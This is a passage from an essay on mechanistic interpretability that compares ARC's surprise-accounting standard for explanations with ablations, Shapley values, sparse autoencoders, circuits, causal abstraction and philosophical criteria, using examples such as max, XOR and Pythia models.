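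This example still satisfies linearity in ARC's sense, which concerns sums of quantities. If we add the outputs of two networks, the effect of removing a from the total is the sum of its effects on each. The error comes from estimating the effect of removing both inputs by adding the single effects, which presumes that a and b do not interact. Like the presumption of independence, this is a sensible default that needs a correction when someone finds a relation. Here the correction is 1. If y is the largest of ten inputs that all equal 1, removing any nine of them changes nothing, so of the 1,023 possible removals, only removing all ten shows that the inputs matter.

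The Shapley value, which the popular method SHAP uses, averages each input's effect over every order of removal. In the max example, the first input removed has an effect of 0 and the second an effect of 1, so each gets a share of 1/2. The shares now add up to 1, but other functions get the same shares:

| Function | Share of a | Share of b | y after removing a alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(a, b) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
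| (a + b)/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| min(a, b) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

So the shares don't predict the result of even the simplest ablation. They divide up an output we already know, and an estimator given only the shares would have no basis for choosing one row over another.

Ablation does produce new numbers, but only by running the altered network. Averaging them over many inputs is random sampling again. The numbers also depend on what replaces the missing component. If a and b are random bits, removing both by replacing each with its average of 1/2 lowers y only to 1/2. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence of this problem in activation patching, where researchers replace activations with those from another run. The results can vary with how they corrupt the input and which score they use.

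Backups like b also occur in real networks. According to Hu and colleagues, when researchers remove attention heads from a language model, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input. If removing a head has little effect, the head may therefore be unimportant or may have a good backup. Hu and colleagues describe a similar case in mice. When researchers briefly silenced one side of a brain area that prepares movements, its activity quickly recovered. When they silenced both sides, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay before the movement. The researchers had to compare the two experiments to tell that either side can keep the plan going and restore the other.

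An ablation result could still be part of an argument in ARC's sense, since it is a fact about the network on one input. But it doesn't come with a rule for extending it to other inputs. The statement "y is the larger of a and b" does apply to other inputs, so if a and b are independent random bits, we can work out that y averages 3/4 without running the network.

### Sparse dictionaries of features

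An easy way to look for a concept in a network is to use a probe, a small model trained to predict the concept from the network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. Hu and colleagues, for example, cite language models that encode grammatical properties the models' task does not require.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long list called a dictionary. It needs no list of concepts in advance. Researchers call each direction a feature and try to work out its meaning afterwards. According to *Evaluating Explanations*, they mainly judge a dictionary by its simplicity and accuracy. To measure accuracy, they can compare the reconstructed activations with the real ones, or put the reconstruction into the first network and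 see how well that network still performs.

The second measure better reflects how much behaviour the features leave unexplained, but the percentage depends on the baseline. Suppose the network's loss is 2.0 normally, 2.4 with the reconstruction, and 10.0 when we set the layer's activations to 0. The dictionary then recovers 95% of the difference between 10.0 and 2.0. If replacing the activations with their averages gives a loss of only 4.0, the same dictionary recovers 80% against that baseline. We can't tell from either percentage which behaviour accounts for the remaining 0.4 increase in loss. A harmful output that occurs once in a billion inputs has almost no effect on any of these losses, so a dictionary could recover 99.99% and still fail to explain it.

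Much of the behaviour also seems to depend on combinations of features. In the crosscoder experiments described earlier, keeping only the largest feature at each unit of one layer removed more than a third of the recovered performance, even after training to discourage such combinations.

Even with a perfect reconstruction, somebody would have to run the network on sampled inputs to estimate the loss. Knowing how often each feature is active isn't enough to avoid this. Suppose two features are each active on 10% of inputs with strength 1, and the next unit computes ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1.5). It outputs 0.5 when both are active and 0 otherwise. Its average output is 0.005 if the features are independent, 0.05 if they always occur together, and 0 if they never do, though the dictionary is the same in all three cases. Estimating the average also requires knowing how the features vary together, which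 ARC hoped to learn through activation modelling.

Dictionaries also assume that the network represents concepts linearly. Suppose a network stores the hour of the day as one of twelve points on a circle. A dictionary with twelve directions, one for each hour, reconstructs every point exactly with a single active feature. Two coordinates also reconstruct every point, but usually both are active, so the twelve directions get a better score for sparsity. With the coordinates, "three hours later" is a quarter turn, whereas the dictionary needs a table with twelve rows, which doesn't show that the rows follow one rule. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) reviews several studies with evidence that some networks seem to represent concepts nonlinearly.

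If the inputs also include half hours, a larger dictionary can find 24 features. This is a simple case of feature splitting, where the number of features depends on the dictionary size the researchers chose. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that this is always a defect, because a network may have no single true decomposition. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. By that standard, the choice between 12 and 24 features hardly matters, but the two coordinates are better than either for predicting how the network adds hours.

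Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 finding that individual features can change when researchers train a new autoencoder on the same activations, while the spaces that groups of features span stay much the same. This fits the circle example, where the plane of the circle would be stable but the directions within it would not. *Evaluating Explanations* reports that scoring dictionaries by description length, instead of by the number of active features, avoids unwanted splitting and makes the features unique. It leaves open the problem of features that improve the reconstruction but hardly affect the network's output. These features are in effect free parameters, and under surprise accounting they would also add to the total surprise while explaining nothing.

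### Circuits

A circuit is a part of the network that reproduces some behaviour without the rest. *Evaluating Explanations* gives three criteria for a good circuit. It should be faithful, meaning it gives the same outputs as the network. It should be complete, meaning that if we remove the same parts from the circuit and from the whole network, the two still agree. It should also be minimal, meaning every part has an effect, even if only after we remove some of the others.

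These criteria deal well with the max example because they make the backup that single ablations miss part of the explanation. A circuit that contains only a outputs 1, so it is faithful. But if we remove a from both the circuit and the network, the circuit outputs 0 while the network still outputs 1 because of b, so the circuit is incomplete. The circuit with both inputs is complete, and it is also minimal, because once b is gone, removing a lowers the output from 1 to 0. However, a circuit with thirty parts has about a billion subsets to check, so researchers settle for approximate answers, and sometimes no circuit meets all three criteria.

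We can run a circuit by itself, usually with less compute than the network needs, and it predicts an output for every input. But getting the average output still takes sampling or a further argument. Using the circuit's average for the whole network also assumes that the omitted parts have no effect. We make the same assumption when we presume that a network has no "anti-curve detector" until someone finds one.

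Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked whether such criteria lead to a single explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three units to compute XOR, then tested every possible circuit in it and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, they found about 536 ways to read each circuit's units as logic gates consistent with the activations, or 45,543 in total. XOR can be built from different intermediate gates, for example as "a or b, but not both" or as "a without b, or b without a".

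They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for XOR and looking for units that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps when their values were changed. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches from 8 to 3,700. These are undercounts, because Méloux and colleagues left out the largest circuits. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of interpretations, but only up to four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

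XOR probably has so many explanations partly because it is such a small behaviour. Its table has four rows, so it carries at most 4 bits of surprise, and fewer than sixteen descriptions can be shorter than 4 bits. By surprise accounting, nearly all of the 45,543 explanations therefore need at least as many bits as the bare table. Four outputs cannot support such detailed claims about the mechanism, and the number of explanations falls with more gates, which is consistent with this. The handwriting network is weaker evidence that the problem persists at scale, because the layers in question were only three units wide. Méloux and colleagues accept that their networks are very different from language models, but argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger models should show why.

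ARC doesn't require an explanation to be unique. If two explanations lead to the same estimate for every quantity, it doesn't matter which one the estimator receives. Méloux and colleagues consider a similar position, that an explanation only needs to predict and control the network's behaviour. But explanations that make the same predictions on XOR can make different ones when the inputs are noisy or somebody changes a unit. They can also differ on whether the network handled a new input in the usual way, so non-uniqueness is a more serious problem for anomaly detection than for estimating an average.

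### Causal abstraction with an unrestricted map

Causal abstraction tests whether a network follows a proposed algorithm by changing the algorithm's intermediate values. In one of Sutter and colleagues' test tasks, the network is given two pairs of items and must answer yes if both pairs match or neither does, and no otherwise. A natural algorithm first works out whether each pair matches. The answer is yes for A, A, B, B, where both pairs match, and no for C, D, B, B, where only the second does.

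We now run the network on A, A, B, B, but replace the part of its activations that supposedly represents "the first pair matches" with the same part from the run on C, D, B, B. If the network follows the algorithm, its answer should change to no. The interchange intervention accuracy is the fraction of such swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

To make a swap, researchers need to know which part of the activations represents the intermediate value. They usually learn a map that rewrites the activations in new coordinates, one group of coordinates for each value in the algorithm, and most restrict it to linear maps such as rotations. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this restriction. Sutter and colleagues proved that without it, any algorithm for the task matches any network perfectly, under five assumptions:

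- The possible inputs are countable, as texts are.
- Different inputs always lead to different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations produces each possible output.
- The network has enough room to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The first four are mild. The idea behind the result is that if the activations still identify the input, a flexible enough map can recover the input, carry out the algorithm's first steps, and put the results into the new coordinates. After a swap, the reverse map can output whatever activations make the rest of the network produce the required answer, so the map itself carries out the whole algorithm.

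A theorem like this could be irrelevant in practice if nobody could learn such maps, so Sutter and colleagues trained some. With their most complex map, networks with random weights scored over 80% on the matching task. The researchers also tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. In each test sentence, one of two people gives something to the other, and the model must name the recipient. With a nonlinear map, untrained models of every size matched the proposed algorithm perfectly. The two smallest models never learned the task, but the researchers could still align the algorithm with them.

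One of ARC's simplest tests detects this failure. If we apply the map and then reverse it without swapping anything, the network's output doesn't change. The algorithm implies that the untrained model should name the right person every time, giving an estimated accuracy of 100%, which a handful of samples would show is wrong. But in the theorem's own case, the network does solve the task, so the estimate is correct whichever algorithm we choose, and testing the network's accuracy cannot reveal that the explanation is empty.

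Linear maps are more informative than complex nonlinear ones. In the largest Pythia model, the score with a linear map rose roughly in step with the model's own performance during training, whereas the score with a complex nonlinear map was almost perfect throughout. But Sutter and colleagues say they cannot turn this into a formal reason to prefer linear maps, and even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model did. They call the result a dilemma because a linear map may miss what a network represents nonlinearly, while researchers using an unrestricted map will find whatever they are looking for.

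Surprise accounting offers one way out. It would count the bits needed to specify the map as part of the explanation, so putting the whole algorithm in the map would gain nothing. Researchers who studied probes had proposed a similar penalty years earlier, but Sutter and colleagues report that the field never settled how to balance a probe's complexity against its accuracy. Another safeguard is to test the map on new cases. The learned map failed when the test sentences used names that were absent from the training sentences.

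### Rival accounts of a good explanation

In *Evaluating Explanations*, Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi take criteria from the philosophy of science. They first require an explanation to be about the model itself, to refer to things that exist inside it, to give a step-by-step causal account, and to make testable predictions. They then compare explanations by a list of virtues, most with a formula. An explanation is accurate if it gives the observed data a high probability, and fruitful if it does the same for data that nobody had when it was proposed. Co-explanation measures how much better an explanation accounts for the observations together than one at a time. Suppose two coins both land heads. If they are separate fair coins, the probability of this is 1/4. If they always land the same way, it is 1/2, though each coin still lands heads half the time. The second explanation therefore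 has log₂(1/2 ÷ 1/4) = 1 bit of co-explanation, and the first has none.

Another virtue comes from the physicist David Deutsch, who argued that a good explanation is hard to vary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi take this to mean that no small change to E increases

log(accuracy of E) − complexity of E.

With logarithms to base 2 and complexity in bits, this is exactly the total in surprise accounting with its sign reversed. The agreement is encouraging because the two proposals have very different starting points. However, the goal in surprise accounting is to find the explanation with the lowest total, whereas an explanation can be hard to vary if it is only better than its neighbours. For ARC's logic circuit, an explanation with a total of 107 bits might be hard to vary even though another has a total of 23.

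Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value general laws, which have no counterpart among ARC's requirements. They rate sparse autoencoders and circuits as poor here and compact proofs as moderate. They compare explaining a network without such laws to naming every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved.

*From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) treats interpretation as an optimization problem. We divide the model into parts, explain each part, and look for the least complex explanation that remains faithful. A faithful explanation must be detailed enough for someone to rebuild each part's behaviour from it to within a tolerance ε, which excludes empty descriptions such as "a mathematical function". One component of complexity is the number of bits needed to describe the parts and how they connect, which depends only on the model.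 The other is how hard it is to relate the parts to ideas a person has, which varies from person to person.

This is close to surprise accounting, but the faithfulness condition is weaker than it looks. The whole is exact if every part is exact, but if each part may be off by ε, the errors can grow as they pass through later parts, as in the crosscoder proof. Someone who cares about a network's average loss would also have to set a tolerance on that loss. The paper is purely theoretical, and Gauderis and colleagues leave the automatic search for better decompositions to future work.

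Hu and colleagues propose rules of inference instead of a score. Their starting point is that every result depends on how the researchers measured it. They then set out five principles:

1. Treat the choice of what to study, such as neurons, features or circuits, as a hypothesis.
2. Distinguish information that is present from information that the network uses.
3. Distinguish showing that a part matters from showing what it does.
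4. Work out how the parts depend on one another.
5. Check what stays the same across training runs and conditions, and reconsider the first choice if necessary.

The second principle explains why relying on probes is a problem, and the third and fourth explain why single ablations are. But the five principles do not determine how much evidence is enough or which of two imperfect explanations is better. A researcher could follow all of them and still be unable to estimate a probability of failure. They are best understood as advice on how to find an explanation, which ARC's requirements do not offer.

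### Must people be able to understand it?

The clearest disagreement with ARC is over readability. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) argue in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that explanations exist to give people understanding. Compression alone is not enough, since a zip file compresses data without making it any clearer. They compare a model that only makes predictions to an oracle, which we can believe only because it has been right before. A good explanation would give us reasons we could examine for ourselves. Their principle of explanatory optimism is the conjecture that people can understand what networks learn, and they argue that the field can succeed only if this is true.

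ARC could reply that its estimator is not quite an oracle, because people could trust it for its general properties, as they trust a proof verifier, though it lacks the verifier's guarantee. The better argument for readability is that a reader may notice something nobody thought to ask about. In the adding network of the previous section, the estimator returns only the requested estimate of average loss, which is 0 whether or not the explanation mentions a switch that can pass on the number from the card. A person who reads about the switch will wonder what happens when the card isn't blank.

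ARC, however, expects large networks to contain structure that no person could follow, so a readable explanation has to leave some of it out. Gauderis and colleagues adopt a weaker version of explanatory optimism as a working assumption, that *most* important behaviour is understandable. That may be enough for science, but a safety case may depend on one input in a billion, and the network's behaviour on that input could easily be among the parts nobody can understand. Readability is also poor evidence of truth. All 45,543 explanations of the XOR network use simple, readable logic gates, yet most of them are incompatible with one another. *Evaluating Explanations* itself warns that some plausible explanations of networks did not match what happens inside them at all.

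*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) partly agrees with each side. Like ARC, it calls for quantitative predictions and favours average-case accuracy over worst-case guarantees. But it also calls for a simple and intuitive theory, and compares one that describes everything to a map as large as the world, which would be of little use. An explanation as large as the network has the same problem, and ARC can defend it only because an algorithm, rather than a person, will read it.

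Readability seems more useful for finding questions than for accepting answers. People need to understand the quantity Y, the assumptions about the data and the reasons for trusting the estimator. Requiring them to also follow every step of the argument would exclude the details that ARC wants to capture. This reasoning depends on having a trustworthy estimator, and nobody has one for trained networks. Until someone does, a readable explanation at least gives people something they can check.

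### Where the rankings differ

The readable explanation of the small transformers in the work on compact proofs is that the network pays most attention to the largest of its four numbers and copies it. This explanation is simple, causal and testable, covers every input with one mechanism, and probably describes all 151 networks. It should do very well by the virtues, the compositional measures and the five principles.

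The explanation predicts 100% accuracy, and the true average is 99.92%. It therefore predicts no failures, but a network with average accuracy gives the wrong answer on about 13,400 of its nearly 17 million inputs. ARC is mainly interested in these failures. Even someone who knows the error rate needs about 157,000 bits to specify which inputs fail, so surprise accounting would favour an addition to the explanation of up to that length if it identified them all. The addition might be an unreadable list of small irregularities in the weights. Gauderis and colleagues would accept it only if the bits it saved outweighed the added difficulty for a human reader, or if the faithfulness threshold required it. Hu and colleagues' fifth principle would count against it, because the irregularities probably differ from one training run to the next. ARC has no such objection, since a deployed network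 comes from a single training run and has its own particular failures.

A developer deciding how to train the next network would instead prefer the common mechanism, or a law about when training produces it, because either would carry over to that network. The list of irregularities is useless for a network that doesn't exist yet. ARC plans to produce a new explanation alongside every training run, so it gives no credit for explanations that carry over.
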